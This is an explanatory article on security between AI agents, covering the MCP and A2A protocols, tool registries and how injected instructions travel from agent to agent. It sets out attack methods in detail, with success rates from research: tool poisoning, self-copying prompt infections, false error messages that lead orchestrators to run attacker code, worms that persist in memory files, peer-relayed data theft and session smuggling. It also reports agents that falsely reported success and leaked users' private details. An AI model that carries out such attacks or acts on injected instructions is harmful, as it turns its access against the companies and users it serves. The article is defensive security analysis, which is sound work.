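# Lateral movement between AI agents and the security of agent tool registries

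## How do AI agents in a company reach tools, data and one another?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It might search a database, answer an email or restart a server. Many companies already run agents. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) cites a survey from the same year in which 57% of professionals reported agents in production. Increasingly, agents also pass work to one another and load their tools from shared catalogues called tool registries.

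Each habit creates a security problem. An attacker who influences one agent may reach systems that only another agent has access to, and a bad entry in a shared registry may affect every agent that loads it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls these problems "insecure inter-agent communication" and "agentic supply chain vulnerabilities" in its list for agentic applications. Both arise from the way agents normally read text, find tools and hand over tasks, and neither requires a programming error in the usual sense.

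### A company with four agents

Consider an invented company with four agents, each with its own job and its own access.

| Agent | Systems it can use | Agents it talks to |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent (reads mail from outside) | Mailbox, ticket store | Knowledge agent |
| Knowledge agent | Wiki, document store | All three others |
| HR agent | Payroll database | Knowledge agent |
| Deployment agent | Code repository, production cluster (the machines that run the live service) | Knowledge agent |

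All four load their tools from one internal registry.

Suppose a customer reports that the export button has stopped working. The ticket agent opens a ticket and asks the knowledge agent whether this is a known fault. The knowledge agent searches the wiki, finds nothing, and asks the deployment agent which version of the software is live. It passes the answer back to the ticket agent, which replies to the customer. Here the knowledge agent acts as an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and decides which other agents to call. The sequence of agents that the task and its permissions pass through is called a delegation chain.

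The ticket agent has rights to two systems, the mailbox and the ticket store, but its reach may be much larger. An agent's reach is the set of systems an attacker starting from that agent can affect, directly or through other agents. The links in the table put the upper limit for the ticket agent at all seven systems, including payroll. How close an attacker could get to that limit depends on which requests each agent carries out for other agents.

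### Instructions and outside material in one text

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. Before each step, the agent's program assembles that text from the operator's standing instructions, the task, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever earlier steps brought in, such as an email or a row from a database. The model then produces either an answer or a request to run a tool with specific arguments. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating until the model gives a final answer or the program hits a limit.

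Developers label the parts of the text by origin and train models to give the operator's part more weight, but this is a learned tendency and can fail. With a conventional database, a programmer can send the query and the customer's data separately, so that a surname that looks like a command is still treated as a surname. A model has no such separation, so it has to infer from the text which sentences are instructions and which are only there to be read, and an email can contain a sentence that looks very much like an instruction.

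That makes prompt injection possible, an attack in which an agent reads text and its model treats that text as an instruction. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in something the agent fetched or received from outside. In the example company, the ticket agent is the obvious target because anyone can send it mail. The HR agent never opens outside mail, but it reads what the knowledge agent sends, so injected text could reach it that way.

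### Lateral movement and the confused deputy

Lateral movement is the established security term for going from the first system an attacker controls or influences to others inside the same organisation. In an ordinary network, an attacker might trick a receptionist into typing a password into a fake login page. The receptionist's computer holds little of value, but it has a saved connection to a shared file server, where an old maintenance script contains the password to the accounts database. The attacker uses that password to log in to the database without breaking its defences, even though the receptionist never had access to the accounts.

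An attacker who targets an agent may not need to steal a password, because the agent already has one. This is an example of an older problem called the confused deputy, in which a component with legitimate rights is led to use them for someone who lacks them. The computer scientist Norm Hardy gave the standard example in 1988. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had the right to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to write its debugging output to a file with the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. This happened because the compiler had no way to keep its own authority separate from the user's request.

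An agent that takes plain-language requests from several parties and has broad rights of its own is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, except that requests to the agent can be phrased in far more ways.

### How an agent reaches tools: the Model Context Protocol

Without a common standard, every pairing of an AI application with an outside system needs its own connector, so N applications and M systems need N × M connectors. If they all use one protocol, they need only N + M implementations. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024 (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026, *A2ABREAK*). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it early in 2025.

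An MCP server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates to an AI application. The application is the host, and the component inside it that handles the exchange is the client. Suppose that the knowledge agent has to look something up in the wiki:

1. **The client connects to the wiki's MCP server.** The server may run on the same machine or somewhere else on the network. Earlier versions of MCP opened with a handshake. Since July 2026 each request carries the protocol version, the client's identity and its capabilities, so the client can go straight to business.
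2. **The client asks for the list of tools.** For each tool the server returns a name, a description and a definition of the parameters it accepts. These are the tool metadata. The server can add other details, such as notes on how the tool behaves.
3. **The client puts the metadata before the model**, in the same text as the instructions and the task.
4. **The model picks a tool** and fills in the arguments, for instance a wiki search for "export button".
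5. **The client sends the call and the server executes it.** The result goes back into the model's text, and the loop continues.

Whoever runs a tool server writes the descriptions of its tools, and the model reads them before any tool has run. This makes tool poisoning possible, which means placing instructions for the model inside tool metadata.

MCP tools are "model-controlled" by design, so the model can find and call them on its own. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call. An agent that works through tickets at night presumably has nobody watching. Clients must treat a server's notes on tool behaviour as untrusted unless they trust the server. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool named "search", and the client has to tell them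 apart. The list of tools can also change after the first connection, and a server that supports change notices should send one to clients that have subscribed.

What a server can do depends on where it runs and which logins it holds. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, points out that a server installed from a registry can use the logins of the person who runs it, read that person's files and connect to whatever their machine can connect to. For the deployment agent, that could include production systems.

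On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI set up under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers. The current version, 2026-07-28, is named after its release date. When the maintainers released it, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They expect to publish the next version on 30 March 2027.

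### How an agent reaches another agent: Agent2Agent

MCP treats whatever an agent connects to as a tool. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for connecting to another agent, possibly one that another company built and runs. Agents use it to find one another, authenticate and hand over tasks. The calling agent does not see the other's model, memory, tools or plan. Lotfi and colleagues call this opaque execution and treat it as central to the design. It lets competitors' agents cooperate without revealing how they work, but the caller cannot check what happened to the task or to any data sent with it.

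The knowledge agent's request to the deployment agent starts with the deployment agent's card, a file that lists an A2A agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The knowledge agent's program can fetch the card from a fixed path on the other agent's domain, look it up in a registry, or have it configured in advance. Several of the card's fields are free text, including the descriptions of the agent and each skill. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe how an orchestrator places these fields in its model's context to choose an agent, usually without a person reading them first. Card text therefore enters the model much as MCP tool descriptions do.

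The knowledge agent then logs in by one of the methods the card lists and sends a message asking which version is live. The deployment agent may simply reply to a quick question, but for longer work it opens a task with an identifier and a state. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes three ways for the caller to follow progress. It can ask repeatedly, hold a connection open and receive updates as they happen, or register an address to which the other agent sends notices. The task may pause any number of times while the deployment agent asks for more information or a further login. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The caller receives any output as an artifact, which might be a file, a block of text or structured data.

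A2A and MCP normally work together. The deployment agent receives its task through A2A and probably uses MCP to query the production cluster. A company doesn't strictly need A2A for internal traffic, because agents built in the same framework can pass text through ordinary function calls or a message queue. Public use of A2A still appears limited. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected only 310 agent cards, though such a scan cannot detect agents inside company networks.

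Google launched A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026, and on 17 August 2026 the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the standard and describes live uses, such as Huawei's phone assistant passing tasks to agents inside apps. Version 1.0 still appears to be current in late 2026, because MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) state that the connector the integration company released on 2 November implements 1.0.0.

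### Three things called a registry

People use "registry" for a public catalogue, a company's internal catalogue, and sometimes the list of servers in a single application. An attacker gets into each differently, and a different person is responsible for each.

The official public catalogue is the MCP Registry. Its maintainers opened it as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and its documentation still calls it a preview. By August 2026, Kraishan could collect entries for 21,643 servers from it. An entry gives the server's name, a description, and where to find and how to start it. The code is hosted elsewhere, usually on a public package site such as npm or PyPI. Publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or internet domain that appears in the server's name. This ties an entry to an account or domain but doesn't show whether the code is safe. The maintainers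 leave code scanning to the package sites and to the marketplaces that copy the catalogue, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*.

Kraishan also noticed that the registry entries contain no tool definitions. The server supplies those when the client asks for its list of tools, so someone who reviews an entry has not yet seen the text that the model will read.

An internal catalogue belongs to one company, whose administrators can copy approved entries from the public registry and add private servers, which the public registry does not accept. They can also restrict developers' software to the servers in the catalogue. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft (2025) previewed controls that let administrators decide which MCP servers developers may use in GitHub Copilot for Xcode, a coding assistant. The four agents in the example company load their tools from such a catalogue,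 so one mistaken approval can affect all four.

The list inside an application determines which servers its agent connects to. Depending on the company's controls, a developer may be able to add a server to this list by hand, even if no catalogue contains it. If an administrator deletes a server from the catalogue, an application that has already installed it may keep using it until someone changes the application's list.

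### The channels between agents

Agents affect one another through more than the requests they send. In the example company there are at least four channels.

Direct messages are the visible channel between agents. When a ticket agent writes to a knowledge agent, the message may well quote the customer's email, which puts a stranger's words into the second model's input.

Replies and status reports go back to the agent that made the request. When the deployment agent answers "version 4.2 is live", that sentence enters the knowledge agent's input like any other text, as do interim updates and error messages, so an agent that only answers questions can still influence the agent that asked.

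Agents can pass information through shared memory and files without sending each other messages. If the knowledge agent saves a summary of a ticket to the wiki, another agent may retrieve that page weeks later for an unrelated task. A log of agent-to-agent messages would not link the email to the agent that read the summary.

The fourth channel is credentials. One agent may give another a login token, which proves the right to use a system. In Kraishan's description of the MCP version of the confused deputy, a server takes a token from its caller and presents it to another system, whose audit trail then attributes the server's actions to the token's original holder. If the agents forward no tokens, each one logs in to the next under its own identity. A2A authentication covers one hop at a time, as Lotfi and colleagues stress, and the original requester's identity is not passed along the chain.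 The deployment agent can confirm that a request came from the knowledge agent but may be unable to tell whether an engineer or a stranger's email started the chain.

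## How does a malicious instruction pass from one agent to the next?

In the example company, a stranger can write to the ticket agent but not to the deployment agent. An instruction in the stranger's email can affect the production cluster only if the ticket agent passes on something that the knowledge agent, and then the deployment agent, will act on. Experiments have shown four ways this can happen. An agent can repeat the injected text in its own output. It can report a false status or error, which changes what the orchestrator does next. It can save the text in a shared store, where another agent reads it later. And an agent may carry out a request because it came from another agent, even though it would otherwise refuse.

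In each of these cases, the last model in the chain receives the text from a part of its own system and does not see the outsider who wrote it. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trace this loss of information to ordinary steps such as summarising, translating and delegating, any of which can drop the origin of a piece of text or the authority behind it.

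### An agent repeats the injected text

If the ticket agent quotes part of a customer's email and states where the words came from, the message keeps some trace of their origin. If it summarises the email instead, the knowledge agent may mistake the customer's demand for the ticket agent's own request.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) planted text in emails, PDFs and web pages that told each agent to include the same text in its output. The text also assigned the agents different jobs and carried any data they had collected. In the data-theft test, one agent read the document, another fetched personal records from a file, and a third wrote the code that sent the records out. The attacker needed all three agents because the tools for the theft were split among them.

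The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in two arrangements. In the first, every agent could read the whole message history, so the planted text could reach a later agent even if one in between ignored it. In the second, agents saw only part of the history, so a single agent that failed to copy the text broke the chain. Attack success was about 20% lower in the second arrangement, and text without instructions to copy itself often failed to get past the second agent. Being the better model did not make GPT-4o safer. It ignored the planted text more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but once compromised, it copied and carried out the instructions more accurately.

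Those models are long outdated, and some newer papers test models that are not much newer. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIArena*, built 1,356 test cases for six multi-agent frameworks but ran them only on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, because queries to newer models cost too much. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31% success rate across 14 attack routes in a six-agent system, again on models from 2024. An and colleagues also found that existing detectors had more trouble with injections between agents than with injections from people, because a compromised agent's message can look just like ordinary work. That finding probably depends less on which model is tested.

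*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) covers the more recent models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-mini. Its attacks target the handovers between agents, and all four types succeeded more than 60% of the time. Agents further down the pipeline recovered in at most 22% of cases, and in fewer than 10% for two of the four types. The choice of attack changed the success rate by about 25 percentage points, while the choice of model changed it by at most 7. These rates apply only once hostile text has reached a handover, so they don't measure how often a stranger's email would get that far.

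### A false error changes what the orchestrator does next

An orchestrator needs status reports from its agents. If the knowledge agent reports that a requested document is locked, the orchestrator should try something else. This ability to recover makes orchestrators useful, but an attacker can exploit it with a false report.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) distinguish two kinds of information that agents exchange. Data is the content an agent was asked to produce, such as a summary of a web page. Coordination metadata, which is separate from tool metadata, consists of the status reports, error messages, progress updates and action histories that the system uses to decide what to do next. A developer might guard the data but still let the contents of an error message determine which agent runs next.

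They model a multi-agent system as a directed graph, MAS = (A, C). A is the set of agents, A₁ to Aₙ, and C is the set of connections between them. A run of the system is an action trace, a list of actions in which each agent's output travels along a connection and helps determine the next action. A normal trace might be:

orchestrator → web agent opens page *d* → orchestrator → answer to the user

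The attacker supplies a document *d′* that changes the part of the trace after an agent has read it:

orchestrator → web agent opens page *d′* → orchestrator → code agent runs the attacker's program

Both traces have the same agents and connections, but the orchestrator chose a different next step based on what its own web agent reported. The web agent had passed on the page's claim as a report about its task, so the orchestrator received what looked like a failed step and a suggested remedy. Triedman and colleagues call this an instance of the confused deputy problem, because a trusted agent presents the attacker's request as its own output.

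The researchers tested three open-source frameworks with few changes to the default settings. AutoGen ran with three orchestrators: Magentic-One, which picks the next agent and keeps a ledger of the task; Selector, which picks the next agent without a ledger; and Round-Robin, which calls the agents in a fixed order. CrewAI and MetaGPT each ran with one orchestrator. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models.

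In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led the agents to download a file, and a false error then led them to run it. The file contained a short program that would give the attacker remote control of the machine. The researchers replaced the final step with a harmless marker and counted a success whenever the system would have run the program. They tested each combination of system and model 60 times, using three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request.

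For comparison, they tried three injection texts from earlier research and also had the user ask for the malicious action outright.

| System | Malicious web page | Earlier injection texts | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

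Triedman and colleagues report these averages, which give the often-quoted range of 45 to 64%. The plain means of the per-model rates printed beside them differ, ranging from 49 to 77%. By either measure, the attack worked about half the time or more on average, and it worked every time for GPT-4o-mini under Round-Robin.

GPT-4o never completed the attack when a user asked for it directly, and it refused 72% of those requests. In the web-page test, however, systems built on GPT-4o would have run the program in 58 to 90% of runs. This comparison within one model is more informative than the averages, because the Gemini models account for 61 of the 67 cases behind the table's high direct-request figures.

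The near-zero column shows that three particular texts failed, which doesn't prove that the systems could resist injection. The false error is also a prompt injection in the broad sense, because text that an agent reads ends up directing it, but it looks like information about the task and so doesn't have to contradict the user's instructions.

Attacks by other routes had mixed results. Those using a malicious file already on the user's machine succeeded in 67 to 77% of runs on AutoGen but only 3% of those on MetaGPT. Attacks using a screenshot of the web page, with no extractable text, succeeded in 27 to 36% of AutoGen runs.

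Some systems continued even after one agent had refused to write the malicious program or had warned about it. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. The refusal or warning stayed with one agent, and the orchestrator saw only an unfinished task or an apparent success.

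All four models date from 2024. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark of systems in which one agent plans and others execute, also found attacks on the planner especially harmful, because its mistakes carry into every later step. The closest test on current products is *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), which used two widely deployed coding agents, Claude Code (Opus 5 directing Haiku 4.5 sub-agents) and Codex (one GPT-5.6 variant directing another). When the orchestrator read the stored material itself, it erred once in 180 runs on Claude Code and never in 180 on Codex. When it delegated the reading, the system erred as often as its weakest agent. The test doesn't repeat Triedman and colleagues' attack, but it suggests that a strong orchestrator still has trouble judging a source it knows only through another agent's report.

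Uncompromised agents also send wrong reports. In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of web agents, some sub-agents concluded that they lacked a tool they needed, although it was available elsewhere in the system. An orchestrator that treated every odd status report as an attack would therefore stop working.

### Influence waits in shared memory

If a ticket summary in the company wiki includes a line from the stranger's email about how to handle future export faults, an agent that reads the summary weeks later sees only a wiki page written by one of the company's own agents. The email isn't in that agent's input.

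In an early example, Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that chatted in random pairs and kept memories of what they heard. Before each reply, an agent retrieved the three memories that scored highest on importance, relevance and recency. When the planted text inflated its own importance score, agents kept retrieving it, and it spread to the whole population, in about five turns for ten agents. Without that manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

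Configuration files are a stronger form of memory because many agents load them at the start of every session and treat them as standing orders. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to chat channels. Once an agent had written the attacker's text into its configuration file, the text survived five restarts in all 90 trials. Some models blocked the harmful command when a new session began, but these agents, which Zhang and colleagues call asymptomatic carriers, could still pass the text to others because the file also contained an instruction to do so.

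*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes the same loop on several agent platforms. An agent writes the attacker's text into a file, and a later session reads the file and acts on it. A paraphrase with the same meaning can work too.

*Bad Memory* (2026) reports that attacks using planted entries in memory files succeeded in 18% of trials on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 23% on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 42% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On Opus, the attack worked 70 to 80% of the time in three of the twelve test conditions and never in the other nine.

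Opus also had the highest persistence rate, with the planted text staying in memory in 93% of cases, compared with 23% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for GPT-5.5. In one example, it identified a planted rule as an injection and refused to follow it but left the deletion to the user, so the rule remained in the next session. This is reasonable for a single assistant with an attentive owner, but in a company where other agents read the same file, a less careful model may follow the rule. That risk is an inference, because *Bad Memory* measured later sessions rather than handovers between different agents.

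### An agent obeys a request because a peer made it

In the simplest case, the knowledge agent sends the deployment agent a clear malicious request, without a quoted email, false error or old file, and the deployment agent carries it out. The model might have treated the same request from a stranger as suspicious, but the knowledge agent usually sends it work. The A2A login doesn't prevent this because it verifies only the last sender.

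Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models treat requests from other agents more leniently. They gave the same models a command that would install malware in a direct prompt, in a document that the agent retrieved, and in a request from another agent. The first two routes were the controls. The agents had the same internal structure throughout, so in principle only the route changed.

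The results changed a good deal between versions of the paper.

| Route | Earlier version (17 models) | Current version (18 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 41% | 94% |
| Poisoned document | 53% | 83% |
| Request from a peer | 82% | 100% |

The figures are shares of models, so 100% means that every model was vulnerable, not that every attempt worked. In the current version, a model counts as vulnerable if the attack succeeded at least once across six prompts, each run up to three times. The earlier version used a single malicious command. With more tries, the direct prompt also succeeded against nearly every model, and the gap between the numbers of models vulnerable to a peer and to a direct prompt shrank from seven to one.

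So the 100% figure is weak evidence for special trust in peers. The earlier version has better evidence, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus refused the command both as a direct prompt and in a document, then ran it when a peer asked. But the set-up for the peer test also differed, in that the receiving agent's instructions said other agents would call on it to complete operations. This may have made it more willing to comply regardless of who was asking.

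Lupinacci and colleagues also gave three models narrower tools, and the receiving agent's tools mattered at least as much as its trust in the sender. With a tool that only checks whether another machine responds, the peer request failed because the receiving model took the machine's address from the message and ignored the rest. Malicious instructions in direct prompts and documents still worked with that tool. With a file-search tool that can also launch other programs, the peer request succeeded on all three models.

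Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) gives an example of a relayed request in a more natural setting. The team attacked an internal platform where over 100 agents, each working for a person, had been posting, trading and messaging one another for weeks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models.

In one case, an attacker wanted private details that a user had entrusted to an agent called Bob. The attacker sent one message to a different agent, Charlie, asking it to help Bob settle in and report back. Charlie wrote Bob a friendly introduction of its own and expanded the request into a questionnaire. Over five messages, Bob disclosed a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, and Charlie relayed them to the attacker. Because Charlie wrote all the messages Bob received, they contained no trace of the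 attacker, and a filter searching them for the attacker's wording would have found nothing.

Checking with others didn't always protect an agent. In another test, the attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names, each of which told the victim to confirm the story with the other two. Many agents complied, and one added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Some resisted, reasoning that agreement among strangers proves nothing. Microsoft Research presents these as case studies and gives no success rates, so they show that the mechanism works on a live platform but not how often.

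AgentWorm reports success rates for newer models. Zhang and colleagues started with one compromised OpenClaw agent and had it try to compromise a second, with up to three attempts of eight turns each. It could share a link to a web page, recommend an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or send the instructions in a message. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the instructions, acted on them after a restart, and then passed them on.

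| Model | Web link | Add-on | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3 | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

The rate across all 2,250 trials was 63%. Repeated attempts account for part of this, as DeepSeek-V3.2 complied 54% of the time on the first attempt and 78% of the time within three attempts.

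Direct messages weakened as they travelled. Each agent reworded the instructions a little, and a coordinator's order became a peer's suggestion. Chains of direct messages lasted an average of 3.0 hops out of a possible five. Links and add-ons, which agents pass on without rewriting, lasted 4.1 and 4.8 hops respectively.

This looks like the opposite of what happened with Charlie, whose rewriting made the attacker's request more convincing. But a self-spreading attack depends on fairly precise instructions surviving every retelling, while the request for Bob's details only had to keep its purpose. Rewording may therefore slow an attack that spreads through a long chain of agents but do little against one that needs a single relay. An attacker needs only one relay, the knowledge agent, to get from the ticket agent to payroll.

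### How much still holds for 2026 models?

Models differ widely in how easily outside text steers them. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) measured indirect prompt injection in general, not specifically through messages between agents. Attacks succeeded 9.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's own agent software, 27% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% on Gemini 3 Pro and 58% on GPT-5.4. The first agent in a chain is therefore much harder to compromise with some models than with others, and one model's rate is a poor guide to another's.

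*From Monoliths to Swarms* supports the same conclusion, reporting success rates of 32% for Claude 4.6, 64% for Claude 4.5, 61% for GPT-5.2 and 62% for GPT-5.4. The Claude models issued a warning in more than 85% of cases, while the GPT models often failed without one, especially in multi-agent set-ups. A warning can help only if it reaches someone who can stop the task, and in some CrewAI runs it appeared only as a comment in the code.

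Microsoft has contrasted Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was nearly immune to injection in a simulated marketplace, with GPT-5, which struggled in the agent network. The two tests used different models as well as different settings, so the contrast doesn't establish that networks make otherwise resistant models vulnerable.

The evidence for the four mechanisms is uneven. Injected text at handovers, instructions in stored files and direct requests from peers have all worked on models released in late 2025 or 2026, at rates from under 20% to over 90%. It is less certain that agents place special trust in peers, because Lupinacci and colleagues' control condition produced nearly the same effect and AgentWorm had no comparable control. The false-error attack has the weakest recent evidence. Its success rates of 45 to 64% come from tests on models from 2024, and the 2026 test of Claude Code and Codex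 supports only the underlying weakness, which is that an orchestrator depends on what its sub-agents report.

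## How does a message between agents become access to another system?

An attacker who gets an agent to act on injected text can influence that agent, but gains a new system only if the agent can use one that was previously closed to the attacker. Influence becomes lateral movement when the receiving agent has rights that the sending agent lacks. In the example company, the ticket agent and the knowledge agent have no systems in common. When the knowledge agent acts on a line from a stranger's email, the stranger gets a chance to use the wiki and the document store, which the ticket agent cannot open.

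Companies often create that difference on purpose. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes Buzz, an assistant at the cloud data company Eon that passes questions to specialist agents. One of these, a triage agent, holds production credentials that Buzz doesn't need and runs as a separate service that Buzz calls through A2A. This is sound practice because an intruder who breaks into Buzz finds no production credentials to steal. But an attacker who influences Buzz can still try to send tasks to the triage agent.

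In *AI agents as attack pivots*, the security consultant Schneider (2026) treats this as a third kind of lateral movement, alongside moving through the network and reusing stolen credentials. Schneider distinguishes it from credential abuse because the attacker never touches the credentials. Changing the HR agent's password therefore doesn't remove the attacker's influence over the agent, though it could shut out someone who had stolen the password.

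Authentication between agents doesn't solve the problem either. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, describes how a company that issues a broad credential for narrow, changing work ends up with an agent that "authenticates perfectly and can reach far past anything it needs".

### Calculating reach

Let S(a) be the set of systems that agent *a* has rights to. Let I(a) be the set of agents that influence starting from *a* can get to, including *a* itself. The reach of *a* is the union of the systems that all those agents hold:

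R(a) = ⋃ S(b), for every agent *b* in I(a)

For the ticket agent, the calculation runs as follows.

| Agent in I(ticket agent) | Hand-offs from the ticket agent | Systems it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent | 0 | Mailbox, ticket store | 2 |
| Knowledge agent | 1 | Wiki, document store | 4 |
| HR agent | 2 | Payroll database | 5 |
| Deployment agent | 2 | Code repository, production cluster | 7 |

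The ticket agent holds two systems and has a reach of seven. Because the knowledge agent talks to all the others, every agent has the same reach, even the HR agent, which holds only payroll. If the company cut the link between the knowledge agent and the HR agent, the ticket agent's reach would fall to six. If the company instead cut the link between the ticket agent and the knowledge agent, that reach would fall to two.

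These figures are upper limits. They include systems that an agent can read but not change, and a narrow tool may not let the receiving agent do what the attacker wants. They also count every hand-off of the instruction as successful, although many fail in experiments.

To allow for failures, suppose that the ticket agent has taken up the stranger's instruction and that each hand-off passes it on half the time. Payroll is two hand-offs away. If the hand-offs are independent, one attempt reaches payroll with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.94. With a pass rate of *p*, *k* hand-offs and *n* attempts, the general formula is

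P = 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ

An attacker may need to send only one email per attempt, so the number of attempts, *n*, can be large. If each of the two hand-offs passed the instruction on one time in ten, a single attempt would reach payroll 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success would be about 10% over ten attempts and about 63% over a hundred.

The assumption of independence is doubtful when the agents share a model. Text that persuades the model in its role as knowledge agent will probably also persuade it as HR agent. If the HR agent always complied when the knowledge agent did, one attempt would reach payroll half the time, and at least one of ten would almost always succeed. But a shared model may respond to the same email similarly each time. If its response never varied, ten copies would have the same 0.25 probability of success as one. The figure of 0.94 could therefore be too low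 or much too high.

Some results from the previous section suggest that repeated attempts help less than the formula implies. In AgentWorm, DeepSeek-V3.2 complied on the first attempt 54% of the time. Independent attempts would have raised that to 90% within three tries, but the measured figure was 78%. Repetition would probably have achieved little in the nine *Bad Memory* test conditions where the attack on Claude Opus 4.7 never worked. An attacker can change the wording between attempts, which makes the outcomes less correlated.

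### A called agent can influence its caller

Network diagrams usually show an arrow from the machine that opens a connection to the machine that answers, and many firewall rules work the same way. Suppose the example company lets the ticket agent open connections to the knowledge agent, and the knowledge agent to the HR and deployment agents, but blocks all other connections between agents. If we count only the connections it can open, the deployment agent can't get to any other agent, so its reach would be two systems.

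That figure is wrong, because replies carry influence too. Text planted in a code comment could shape the deployment agent's answer about the live version, then influence what the knowledge agent sends to the HR agent. The deployment agent's reach is seven, although it never opens a connection to another agent. The calculation of I(a) therefore has to treat every link that carries replies as two-way.

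Eon's orchestrator gave other agents' replies a lot of weight, even with no attacker involved. A specialist agent would report, for instance, how many tasks had succeeded in the past week, but not which tables the number came from or how fresh they were. According to Schifter, the orchestrator then presented the number as fact. Eon added an extension that sends the query, the sources and any caveats along with the answer. Some remote errors also arrived with no content for the orchestrator's model to read, so it didn't detect the failure and answered from whatever it already had.

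An A2A task can pause any number of times for more input, which gives the called agent several chances to influence its caller. In October 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack that exploits such exchanges and named it agent session smuggling. In this attack, a user's agent delegates a task to a malicious remote agent, which sends extra requests within the same session before returning the expected answer. The user may see only the original question and the final answer.

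In Unit 42's demonstrations, a financial assistant called a malicious research assistant, which got it to disclose details of its instructions and tools and to buy shares that the user had not asked for. The research assistant had no access to the trading tool, so it acted through the agent that had called it. These were proofs of concept and don't give a success rate for other agents.

### What the A2A specification permits

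When an attack succeeds even though the login between two agents works correctly, the fault may lie in the software or in the standard it follows. Lotfi and colleagues looked for faults in the standard. Their framework, A2ABreak, turns version 1.0 of the A2A specification into a finite-state machine, which lists the states an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one state to another.

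1. **Extracting statements.** Claude models went through the specification twice, once for definitions and once for rules, and produced 929 structured statements. The framework then checked these against the original text.
2. **Building the machine.** Only 283 of the statements described states or transitions. From these the framework built a separate machine for each of six stages, such as discovery and authentication, then joined them and removed duplicates. The result had 37 states and 76 transitions.
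3. **Searching for attacks.** A model looked for sequences of permitted steps that would defeat a security goal stated in the specification. A further check tried to refute each candidate, and the researchers reviewed the survivors.

Lotfi and colleagues assume that every party, including the attacker, follows the mandatory rules and recommendations and turns on optional protections such as signed agent cards. They count a weakness only if none of these measures prevents the attack, which excludes cases where a company forgot to turn on a safeguard. The weaknesses they found don't mean that every A2A deployment is vulnerable, because developers can add checks that the specification doesn't require, and the researchers did not test running software.

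They found 11 weaknesses.

| Stage | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Discovery | No attestation of skills; unclear trust in the keys that sign agent cards |
| Starting a task | Conversation contexts without an owner |
| Carrying out a task | Updates that continue after revocation of access; no integrity protection for output sent in pieces; conflicts between simultaneous requests; unverified addresses for notices |
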